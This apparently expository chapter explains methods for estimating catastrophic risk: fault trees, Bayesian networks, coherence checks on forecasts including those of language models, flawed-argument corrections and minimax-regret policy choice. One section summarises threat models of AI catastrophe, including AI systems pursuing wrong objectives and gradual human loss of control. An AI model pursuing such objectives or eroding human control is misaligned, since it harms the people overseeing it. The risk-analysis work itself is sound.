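Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first was availability, the habit of judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who sees no ignition branch may not think of ignition problems. The second was ambiguity about where a cause belongs. Someone who thinks of a faulty ignition switch might count it under "battery". The third was credibility, since people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

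The researchers varied how credible the cover story was. They also asked people to list causes of the fault and, in another task, to sort causes into categories, which let them examine availability and ambiguity separately. They concluded that biased availability is a broad threat to likelihood estimates, and that ambiguity can add to the problem.

If availability is the main explanation, asking experts to give "all other causes" a higher probability will not help much, because no other causes come to mind. It might work better to have several people list causes separately before they see a tree. The food analysts could ask a shipping broker, a plant scientist and a naval officer how the country might run out of food. The naval officer would probably mention a blockade at once. Clearer definitions of the branches would resolve the ambiguity, as they did for vague states in a morphological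 field.

### Counting the routes to an AI catastrophe

Regulators have started to ask AI developers for risk models of this kind. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to work out what is missing. They focused on catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on some ways people could lose control of AI systems.

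They compare two leading proposals. Scenario-based estimation fits their general description of good practice, which is to map the causal path from a hazard to the harm and then estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The other proposal uses Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds, the levels of danger that a society will not accept.

A network helps set thresholds because an analyst can run the calculation backwards. She fixes the highest chance of harm she will tolerate, then finds what evidence would push the estimate above it. In the crop disease example, a government that would accept at most a 25% chance of losing the second country's harvest should act as soon as the first country's harvest fails. For AI, the evidence could be a score on a capability test, the result of testers' attempts to make a system misbehave, or a real incident. Jackson and colleagues count the ability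 to update estimates with new evidence as one of the main advantages of networks. They also warn that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for them.

Neither a scenario nor a network can include a danger that nobody has named. The workshop report lists coverage of the "risk universe" among its open questions, and the problem is worse for AI than for reactors. A nuclear engineer can specify most of the ways a plant might fail, because the plant does one job in one place. General-purpose AI systems do many jobs in settings that their designers never saw, so nobody knows how many branches the OR gate at the top of the fault tree should have.

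One response is to search for hazards systematically instead of starting with the scenarios people already discuss. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment to do this for AI. An assessor works through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, what it can act on, and the areas of life it could affect. She traces possible harms forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, call the method robust and defensible. It should catch some dangers that a discussion of familiar scenarios would miss, but only those that its categories bring to the assessor's mind.

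In another recent analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to give a total risk. They separate four kinds of starting point: AI systems that pursue the wrong objectives, people who use AI to do harm, failures inside organisations, and competition that rushes unsafe systems into use. From there, a catastrophe would have to spread, every attempt to stop it would have to fail, and then every attempt to recover would have to fail too. Blocking one step reduces the risk from that route, but they argue that analysts must also examine alternative routes and shared weaknesses before claiming anything about the overall risk.

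Their account includes a route that Carlsmith's six premises would miss, in which people hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. This could happen gradually, with no disaster along the way and perhaps amid growing prosperity. Carlsmith built his chain to estimate a narrower danger, and its fourth premise requires power-seeking systems to cause more than $1 trillion of damage.

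Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, and they reject any single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access for every route. For example, a person misusing a system could do great harm even if the system had little autonomy. This approach avoids false precision, but a government can't use it to compare how much risk each route poses, which it would need to do before deciding how to divide a limited budget between them.

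### Separating storytellers from underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that catastrophic AI risk is hard to estimate mainly because analysts cannot complete the list of possible events. They attribute this partly to the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to judge future dangers only by past ones. Slovic and colleagues, drawing on research from 1962, describe the same habit among people who live on flood plains. Managers seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the upper limit on the losses they should worry about.

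In their proposed remedy, called dark speculation, one group writes detailed stories about catastrophes that have never happened. A separate group of insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, then estimates how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the process starts again.

The US government already asks insurers to do part of this. In one exercise for its terrorism insurance programme, a car bomb explodes on a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. It contains 100 pounds of explosive and a large quantity of radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about ten kilometres to the north-east. Insurers have to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, but not how likely the attack is. Dark speculation would require both estimates, and the likelihood is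 much harder to check.

The mathematics starts from a standard insurance model. If *N*(*t*) catastrophes happen by time *t*, and the *i*-th one causes a loss of *Z*ᵢ, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(t)

In the simplest version, catastrophes occur at a constant average rate, and the size of each loss does not depend on how many there are. The expected loss per year is then the yearly rate multiplied by the average loss per catastrophe. Suppose the food analysts imagine a crop disease that occurs once in 200 years and costs $40 billion, and an eruption that occurs once in 500 years and costs $100 billion. Each adds $0.2 billion to the expected yearly loss, for a total of $0.4 billion. An estimate based only on the country's past disasters would be zero.

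Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already happened. Writing stories moves events from the first group, where nobody can price them, to the second. In their model, repeating the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on history alone. That result depends on the model's assumptions, including those about the cost of the work. It shows how the procedure could help but does not test whether real underwriters price such stories well.

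It makes sense to keep the two groups apart, because people who have just written a vivid story are poor judges of how likely it is. The early debate about genetic engineering shows what can happen without a second group. Leading researchers raised the remote possibility that newly created organisms might escape from laboratories. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. An underwriter who had to name a price might have calmed that discussion. Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency.

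Underwriters still have to read the stories, though, and a vivid one may influence them too. Carpenter and colleagues want "thick" narratives, with plenty of detail about causes and what might limit the damage. Such detail helps an underwriter estimate losses, but every added detail also makes the exact story less likely. The chance of a particular bomb exploding on a particular corner is practically zero, so the underwriter needs to price the whole class of similar attacks, and someone has to decide which attacks belong in it. If one story describes a bomb in Atlanta and another a bomb in any large American city, adding their probabilities would count an Atlanta bombing twice.

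## Checking the probabilities and allowing for a wrong argument

Estimates that look reasonable separately can give a nonsensical result when combined, for example if they count the same bombing twice. Analysts can catch many such errors by checking their numbers against the rules of probability. They also need to allow for the chance that the argument behind the numbers is wrong, because these checks can't detect that.

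### The rules, and a violation

Coherent probabilities obey the chain rule, and they never make a harvest collapse followed by an export ban more likely than a collapse. They also obey two other rules:

- Outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility have probabilities that sum to 1.
- P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A), which is the law of total probability.

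Suppose an adviser sees a 30% chance that a crop disease will reach the main exporting countries in the next ten years. If it does, she sees a 50% chance that they will ban grain sales. She puts the chance of both at 25%. The 25% is below the 30%, as it must be, but it breaks the chain rule, which gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. She could fix this by lowering the 25% to 15%, by raising the chance of the disease to 50%, or by raising the chance of a ban after the disease to 83%. These are very different views of the danger, and the rules of probability can't show which one she should adopt.

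### Why incoherent numbers lose money

The usual argument for coherence is about gambling. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose the adviser treats her probabilities as fair prices, at which she will either buy or sell. A gambler then makes three deals with her:

1. He sells her a ticket for $25 that pays $100 if the disease arrives and exporters ban sales.
2. He buys a ticket from her for $15 that pays $50 if the disease arrives.
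3. He buys a ticket from her for $50 that pays $100 if exporters ban sales. If the disease doesn't arrive, they cancel this deal and she refunds him.

| What happens | Deal 1 | Deal 2 | Deal 3 | Gambler's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | +$25 | −$15 | $0 | $10 |
| Disease, no ban | +$25 | +$35 | −$50 | $10 |
| Disease and ban | −$75 | +$35 | +$50 | $10 |

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a gambler can do this to anyone whose probabilities are incoherent, but to nobody else. This adviser could refuse to bet, but she would still have the inconsistency that the gambler exploits, which is that she values the same thing at both $15 and $25. A government that relied on her numbers might pay different amounts for the same protection, depending on the wording of the question.

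### Moving to the nearest coherent set

A common way to repair incoherent probabilities is to replace them with the nearest coherent set, found by minimising the sum of the squared changes. The earlier calculation that reconciled the adviser's statements about trade used this method. Suppose an analyst gives four exclusive and exhaustive outcomes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2. The nearest coherent set is 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. For the crop disease, the same method changes 0.30, 0.50 and 0.25 to about 0.34, 0.52 and 0.18.

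This repair can reduce the probability of a rare disaster to zero. Suppose an analyst gives a collapsed harvest 2%, a poor one 48% and a normal one 62%, for a total of 112%. The nearest coherent set is 0%, 43% and 57%. Dividing each number by the total instead would leave the collapse at 1.8%. Analysts should therefore check what a repair does to small probabilities.

Even with larger probabilities, the repair can make a correct forecast wrong. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the repair improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it moves the first forecast away from the correct value.

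### An experiment with intelligence analysts

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested this kind of repair alongside the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a procedure that British and American government handbooks recommend. An analyst draws a grid of hypotheses and evidence, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. She adds up only the negative ratings and prefers the hypothesis with the smallest total against it. A hypothesis with four pieces of strong support and one strong objection therefore ranks below one with hardly any support and one mild objection.

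Fifty British intelligence analysts took part, with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly chose half of them to learn the technique and use it in the test. The others worked however they liked and had the training afterwards. Everyone read about a person from an invented region with four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which of these the person had. They estimated the probability that the person belonged to each tribe. Two of the tribes were friendly and two were hostile, so the analysts also estimated the probability that the person came from a friendly tribe and the probability that the person came from a hostile one.

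The four tribal probabilities should have summed to 100%, but on average they summed to 154% among the analysts who worked freely and 177% among those who used the technique. The probabilities for "friendly" and "hostile", however, summed to 98% and 95% respectively in the two groups. Dividing a possibility into parts had made it seem more likely, much as splitting a branch of a fault tree made that branch seem more important.

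Mandel and colleagues compared the answers with those from Bayes' theorem, which were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The average error was 21 percentage points without the technique and 26 with it. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives no evidence that the technique improves accuracy and only weak evidence that it reduces it. The analysts who used the technique were much better at recognising which characteristics were informative, but their probabilities were no more accurate.

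Moving each analyst's four numbers to the nearest coherent set cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15, a reduction of 35%. Averaging the repaired numbers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9 points, or 61% below the original error, and most of the benefit of averaging came with the first three people. Giving more weight to analysts whose original numbers were more coherent did slightly worse than equal weights, although it had helped in earlier studies. One of those studies used general knowledge questions, where the more coherent people may also have known more, whereas all the analysts in this study had the same information.

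Even after the 35% improvement, the typical analyst was slightly less accurate than someone who ignored the evidence and answered 25% for every tribe, who would have been wrong by 13.5 points on average. The repair removed the excess from the total, but it could not show which tribe was most likely. Only the averaged group did clearly better than the 25% answer. The task was also much easier than estimating a catastrophic risk, because the analysts had every relevant frequency and a correct answer existed.

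### Does consistency predict accuracy in AI forecasters?

Catastrophes are too rare to show which forecasters are accurate. If coherent forecasters were also more accurate, a government could use coherence to choose between them now. AI models are convenient for testing whether coherence goes with accuracy, because researchers can ask them thousands of related questions separately, so that no answer influences another. One of the early checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) relied on the fact that the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest cannot fall over time.

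The answer depends partly on which rule the researchers check. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules on the models of that time. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Models that broke the chain rule less were usually more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Another rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1, which a forecaster can satisfy by answering 50% to everything. For that rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that obeyed it better were, if anything, less accurate.

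More recent results suggest that coherence can help identify which models are more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 language models about the next day's share prices and calculated the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against each. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar staked. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. However, the differences in accuracy were small, and some models may have seen the actual prices in training.

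In the same experiment, an irrelevant remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% made one model's forecasts less coherent. Asking about all 14 related events at once removed nearly all of that model's incoherence. This would be an easy precaution with human advisers too, but it may not be enough, since the intelligence analysts gave their four probabilities one after another and the total still exceeded 100%.

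Inconsistency can also show which of a forecaster's answers to distrust. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven recent models for a probability directly, then asked separately for the probabilities needed to calculate it by the law of total probability. In every model, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when the gap between the two results was larger, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, since two very different answers can't both be close to the truth. When the gap was large, the direct answer was usually the worse one for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the calculated answer had the larger average error for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A gap is therefore a reason to recheck both answers.

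*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), however, concludes that coherence and correctness "do not scale together". When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular coherence rules, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

Yuan and colleagues had more success by using the reasons behind the forecasts. In a test on nearly 1,600 questions, moving an AI forecaster's answers to the nearest coherent set improved its Brier score by 2.8%. They then trained a second model to reconcile each group of related forecasts using the reasoning behind them, which improved the score by 9.3% but left some inconsistencies. Without the reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%. The adviser who gave 25% for a crop disease followed by an export ban should also go back to her reasons before anyone adjusts her numbers. She may have been thinking of a particularly severe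 disease when she estimated the chance of both.

All these tests used questions whose answers were known or soon would be, so they cannot show whether, for a catastrophe, a coherent estimate of one in a million is any better than a coherent estimate of one in a thousand.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Probabilities can be coherent and still be very wrong, like the 90% chance of a harvest collapse next year. An expert's estimates may all be consistent with each other because they rest on the same mistaken theory.

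This matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the disaster, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X given argument sound) × P(sound) + P(X given argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. Then

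P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the risk in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would make almost no difference to the total, while halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve it.

Allowing for a flawed argument hardly changes larger estimates. The food analysts' fault tree gave a 14.2% chance of running out of food. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw could raise the total to no more than 14.3%, even if a flaw meant that food was certain to run out.

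One objection is that a flaw in an argument might just as well mean that the true risk is lower. This is fair when the estimate is 14%, but when it is one in a billion, almost any other estimate would be higher. Another objection is that Ord and colleagues' own argument might be flawed. They accept this and calculate the effect for a case where their method raises a risk from one in a billion to one in a million. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the original figure should stand, the risk is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure.

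### How often arguments fail

Nobody has reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use evidence from other fields. According to one analysis of a medical database, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Most retractions are for honest mistakes, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, despite having good reason to be careful. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

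These figures support a flaw rate of at least 1 in 1,000 for ordinary scientific work, but they measure different things. The analyst has to use the same definition of "flawed" in both parts of the second term, or the risk will come out too high. If she counts every slip, flaws will be common but will rarely matter, since a rounding error, for example, seldom turns a safe experiment into a dangerous one. Counting only mistakes that would overturn the conclusion makes flaws rarer and more dangerous.

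Ord and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given theory) × P(calculations correct)

NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory was incomplete. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

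### The particle colliders

Some physicists and members of the public feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One worry was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States could produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation, relying partly on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time.

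That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated yearly risk. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the analysis did not account for the bias in any record kept by survivors, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and estimated a risk below one in a trillion per year, which showed that the flaw had not concealed a danger.

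For the more powerful Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the main fear was that it would create a black hole. Ord and colleagues asked what a reader would have to believe to accept the risk. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of destroying the Earth must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. They considered it "overly bold" to assume a figure that low without an argument for it, and wanted further analysis before the collider ran.

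The collider has since operated for years without disaster. This does not settle the dispute, because that outcome would be likely whether the annual risk was one in a billion or one in a thousand.

### Where the remaining number can come from

The probability of disaster given a flaw is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. The 1% in the example above is only an illustration. Someone free to choose any number could make almost any activity look unacceptable.

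The reader can start from what she believed before she saw the argument, since a flaw that makes the argument worthless leaves her no reason to change that belief. For a harvest collapse, she could return to the estimate of 1 in 150 per year, which came from sixty years of records with no collapse. This does not help much with a new kind of experiment, for which she has no useful earlier estimate.

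Dividing flaws by type gives her easier questions to answer. Suppose she estimates a 1% chance of a calculation error that would raise the risk to one in a million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken theory that would raise it to 1%. The possible calculation error adds one in 100 million to the total risk, and the possible mistake in the theory adds one in a million. She should therefore spend her time checking the theory, even though a calculation error is a hundred times more likely.

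She could also look for past cases in which experts wrongly declared something safe. Castle Bravo shows that this can happen even in a serious experiment with high stakes. But people remember such failures better than the many assurances that proved correct, so a list of famous mistakes would exaggerate the risk.

Critics objected that the formula would forbid even actions with no plausible way of causing a catastrophe, such as dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out in the decision. This reply doesn't work for a collider, because physicists had described specific ways in which running it could cause a disaster, but no comparable way in which leaving it off could.

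The best source for the missing number is a second argument that still works if the first one fails. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider contained three successive arguments. The first was that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate at once. The second was that, if they did not, they would keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. The third was that, if they also lost their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain dense stars, which have survived for a long time.

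If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. If the risk of disaster is 1% when both fail, flawed arguments add 1 in 100 million to the total risk, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a single argument. But two arguments that share a theory can fail together, like the five cooling systems whose cables ran side by side. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, using different theories and models, and appointing a "red team" whose job is to show that the danger is real.

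## Getting from scenarios to a policy

Even after these checks, a government may not have a probability it trusts. It can often still choose a policy by comparing how well each option would turn out in each scenario and working out how much the probabilities would have to change to make another option better.

Suppose the food analysts narrow their list to three worlds. In the mild one, the harvest loss is moderate, trade stays open and rationing works. In the other two, the loss is severe and trade closes, but rationing works in one and fails in the other. A single score for how people behave in a disaster determined which of these severe worlds passed the cross-impact test. The hypothetical costs below are in billions of dollars over the next ten years and include a value for lives lost.

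| Policy | Mild | Severe, rationing works | Severe, rationing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Small reserve | 5 | 20 | 70 |
| Large reserve | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The large reserve costs 15 even if nobody needs the grain. It costs no more in the severe world where rationing works, because the stored grain is then enough to feed everyone.

### Dominance and regret

One policy *dominates* another if it costs no more in any world and less in at least one. A large reserve in damp silos, where some of the grain rots, might cost 15, 25 and 45 in the three worlds. The government can reject it without knowing any probabilities, because the same reserve in dry silos is never worse. But no policy in the table dominates another. The large reserve is the cheapest in both severe worlds and the most expensive in the mild one.

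Even dominance is a safe guide only if the policy does not affect which world comes about. If farmers stopped growing substitute foods because they expected the state to feed everyone, a reserve could be cheaper in every world and still be a mistake, because it would make the expensive worlds more likely.

When no policy dominates, the government can compare regrets. The *regret* of a policy in a given world is its cost minus the cost of the best policy for that world. *Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

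| Policy | Mild | Severe, rationing works | Severe, rationing fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0 | 45 | 70 | 70 |
| Small reserve | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Large reserve | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Under this rule, the government builds the large reserve because doing so wastes at most $15 billion, whereas the small reserve could leave it $40 billion worse off than it needed to be.

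A simpler rule is to choose the policy with the lowest cost in the worst case, which here is also the large reserve. But the two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the analysts add a world in which harvests fail for ten years and stored grain only postpones the deaths, so the costs are 500, 505 and 515. The worst-case rule now selects no reserve, because a reserve only adds to the cost in that world. The regrets there are only 0, 5 and 15, so minimax regret still selects the large reserve.

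### When the list changes the answer

A serious weakness of minimax regret is that the choice depends on which worlds the analysts happened to list. If they delete the famine because they trust people to cooperate, the largest regrets become 45, 5 and 15, and the choice becomes the small reserve.

Adding a world can have the same effect. An adviser might imagine a world in which large purchases of grain would frighten exporters into a ban, with costs of 0 for no reserve, 10 for a small one and 60 for a large one. The large reserve's biggest regret rises to 60, and the small reserve again has the lowest, at 40. Because the rule ignores probabilities, the result is the same whether the added world has a 1 in 3 or a 1 in a million chance.

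The choice also depends on which policies are being compared. Suppose the government could spend the money on hospitals instead, for a net benefit of 30 in the mild world and none in the severe ones. The costs of this policy are −30, 60 and 100. Its largest regret is 70, so the government would not choose it. But its benefit in the mild world raises the large reserve's regret there to 45, so the government would now prefer the small reserve, whose largest regret is 40. Adding hospitals to the list has changed the preferred size of the reserve, although the government has learned nothing new about reserves. A minister might reasonably find this a poor reason to build fewer silos, though a defender could say that regret is supposed to reflect missed opportunities, and hospitals are one.

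Analysts can at least test how much a recommendation depends on each listed world by removing the worlds one at a time. With the original three, the large reserve is still recommended if they remove the mild world or the severe world where rationing works. That changes only if they remove the famine, so a challenge to the recommendation would best focus on whether the famine belongs on the list.

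### Break-even probabilities

A *break-even probability* is the probability at which two policies have the same expected cost. A policy's expected cost is the average of its costs across the possible worlds, weighted by the chance of each. The government can calculate the break-even probability without knowing the true probability, then judge whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower.

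Suppose first that rationing would fail in a severe world, and let *p* be the chance of that world, with the mild world as the only alternative. The small reserve then has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*) + 70*p*, and the large one 15(1 − *p*) + 30*p*. They are equal when *p* is 20%. Repeating this for each pair of policies, and for the case where rationing would work, gives the following ranges:

| If the world turns severe | No reserve is cheapest | Small reserve is cheapest | Large reserve is cheapest |
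|---|---|---|---|
| Rationing would fail | below 14% | 14% to 20% | above 20% |
| Rationing would work | below 11% | 11% to 67% | above 67% |

If the chance of a severe world is anywhere between 20% and 67%, the choice between a small and a large reserve depends entirely on whether people would cooperate. The government may not need to be sure about this. At a 40% chance of a severe world, wrongly choosing the small reserve adds 10 to the expected cost, while wrongly choosing the large one adds only 4. The large reserve is therefore the better choice if rationing has more than a 29% chance of failing. In general, if *f* is the chance that rationing fails in a severe world, the large reserve beats the small one when

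*p* > 2 / (3 + 7*f*)

The adviser's event tree had rationing fail after half of all severe losses, which puts the threshold at 31%.

The government's earlier estimates fall on both sides of these thresholds. The best guess from the harvest records, 1 in 150 per year, amounts to 6.5% over ten years, which would favour no reserve. The upper limit is 5% per year, or 40% over ten years, which would favour a small or large reserve depending on *f*. The fault tree for running out of food gave 9.7% without a blockade and 14.2% with one. If the analysts use these figures as the chance of a severe world, 9.7% favours no reserve. At 14.2%, the small reserve is cheapest if rationing would work, and costs about the same as no reserve if it would fail.

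Minimax regret favours the large reserve, but none of the analysts' central estimates does. The government can still choose it. If a severe world has a 14.2% probability and rationing is certain to fail in it, the large reserve has an expected cost of $17.1 billion, compared with $14.2 billion for the small one. The government would be paying about $3 billion to reduce the cost of a famine from $70 billion to $30 billion. Ministers can debate whether that is a good price more easily than they can debate regret.

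Break-even probabilities also limit the influence of far-fetched scenarios. If the famine has a 30% chance, the small reserve is cheaper than the large one only if the nervous-exporters scenario has at least a 12.5% chance. An adviser who thinks that scenario has a 1% chance can keep it on the list without changing the policy.

### Which scenarios to carry forward

Ministers will not read thousands of scenarios, so someone has to select a few. The most likely scenario is a mild one in which a reserve is useless, so planning for it alone would mean having no reserve.

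Planning for the worst case requires deciding how extreme that case should be. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, note that the highest projections of sea level in 2100 have varied greatly between scientific assessments. A worst case that is too mild leads to overconfidence, and one that is too extreme can waste money. As the ten-year famine showed, an extreme enough case can even become an argument for doing nothing.

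The economist Robin Hanson suggests a different criterion in *Rah Simple Scenarios*. He thinks analysts should choose some features of a baseline scenario because they make it easy to work out the consequences of the baseline and of simple variations on it. For example, even if a major war is likely in the next century, a baseline without one makes it easier to study the effects of a war between India and Pakistan, or between China and Taiwan. He compares this to looking for lost keys under a lamppost, which is a good place to start planning the search even though the keys are probably not there.

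Hanson does not want ease of analysis to be the only criterion. A scenario in which an asteroid kills everyone is extremely simple, since nothing of social interest happens afterwards, but it is rarely helpful. A reader replied that all sciences simplify, and that the real danger is treating an incomplete list of scenarios as complete. Hanson's advice works for choosing a baseline but could be harmful if used to choose the whole list. The severeScenario where rationing works is easier to analyse than the famine, because its costs are mostly the price of grain. If the food analysts kept only the scenarios that are easy to analyse, they would drop the famine and build the small reserve.

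The most useful worlds for choosing a policy are those in which the policies have very different results. The three policies differ by 70 in the ordinary famine but by only 15 in the ten-year famine, which is the worst world on the list.

### Testing a policy across many futures

*Robust decision making* uses computers to search for such worlds. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed it at RAND for what they call deep uncertainty (*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, 2003). Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes.

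The analysts start with a candidate policy and simulate its results in hundreds to millions of possible futures. They look for the futures in which it does badly, work out what those have in common, revise the policy and test it again. They want a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and values, even if it is not the best in any of them.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on global sustainable development in the twenty-first century, using a modified version of a simple computer model called Wonderland and four ways of ranking outcomes. They found no robust policy among those that fixed near-term effort in advance. The policy they settled on set ten-year targets for environmental performance and adjusted the effort every year, but relaxed it if costs grew too high. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) call this a safety valve in *Shaping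 the Future*.

They then asked a group of RAND experts, standing in for people with different interests, to invent surprises that would break with current trends, and tested the policy against those surprises. Finally, they described the few futures in which the policy still failed, so that decision-makers could see what risks they would take by adopting it. They presented the work as a demonstration and did not recommend the policy to any government.

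In the food example, the revised policy might be a small reserve combined with contracts to buy more grain as soon as one large exporting country reports a failed harvest. Suppose this costs 8, 18 and 35 in the three worlds. Its largest regret is 8, about half that of the large reserve. The analysts then look for futures in which this policy fails, and find that a volcanic eruption could ruin every country's harvest at once. The warning would then come too late, and the cost in a famine would be 73 instead of 35. If a famine has a 20% chance, the revised policy is still better than the large reserve unless the warning would come too late in more than 61% of famines. At a 40% chance, that limit falls to 14%. The government now needs to know how much warning it would have, which nobody had asked when the only choice was the size of the reserve.

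A policy that succeeds in 90% of the simulated futures does not have a 90% chance of success, because the analysts chose which futures to simulate. Including twice as many eruptions would lower the percentage without changing the real danger. The futures also all come from the same model, so an error in the model can affect all of them, however many there are.

### Raising a container terminal in Los Angeles

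Researchers studied a real decision at the Port of Los Angeles, which has twenty container terminals. The terminals' edges are about 3.7 metres above mean sea level, and high-voltage cables run underneath at 2.8 metres. None of the terminals had flooded in recent decades, and the highest departure from the usual sea level recorded over about a century was roughly 1.5 metres. But a terminal can last for decades, and protecting it against a much higher sea is far cheaper during a major upgrade than at any other time.

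Sriver and colleagues asked what would have to be true for this protection to be worth buying at an upgrade in 2020, and then whether the science made those conditions likely enough. They assumed that it would cost 1% of the price of the upgrade. Without it, frequent flooding might force the port to replace the terminal early. If that happened τ years after the upgrade, and the terminal would otherwise have lasted *L* years, the saving from protection, as a fraction of the upgrade's price, would be

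*e*^(−0.05τ) × (*L* − τ)/*L* − 0.01

The first term reduces the value of later savings by 5% a year. The second is the share of the terminal's life that flooding would have destroyed, and the 0.01 is the cost of the protection. If flooding does not become a problem within the terminal's life, the port loses the 1%.

By this formula, if flooding would force a terminal built to last 60 years to close after 30, protection avoids a loss worth 11.2% of the upgrade. If protection costs 1% of the upgrade, the break-even probability is 1/11.2, or about 9%. If the terminal would close only after 50 years, the loss is worth 1.4%, and the break-even probability rises to 73%. Even for a terminal that lasts a century, protection is not worth 1% today if flooding is certain to force closure but will do so more than about 69 years from now. Sriver and colleagues considered 1% near the upper end of what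 the port might reasonably spend.

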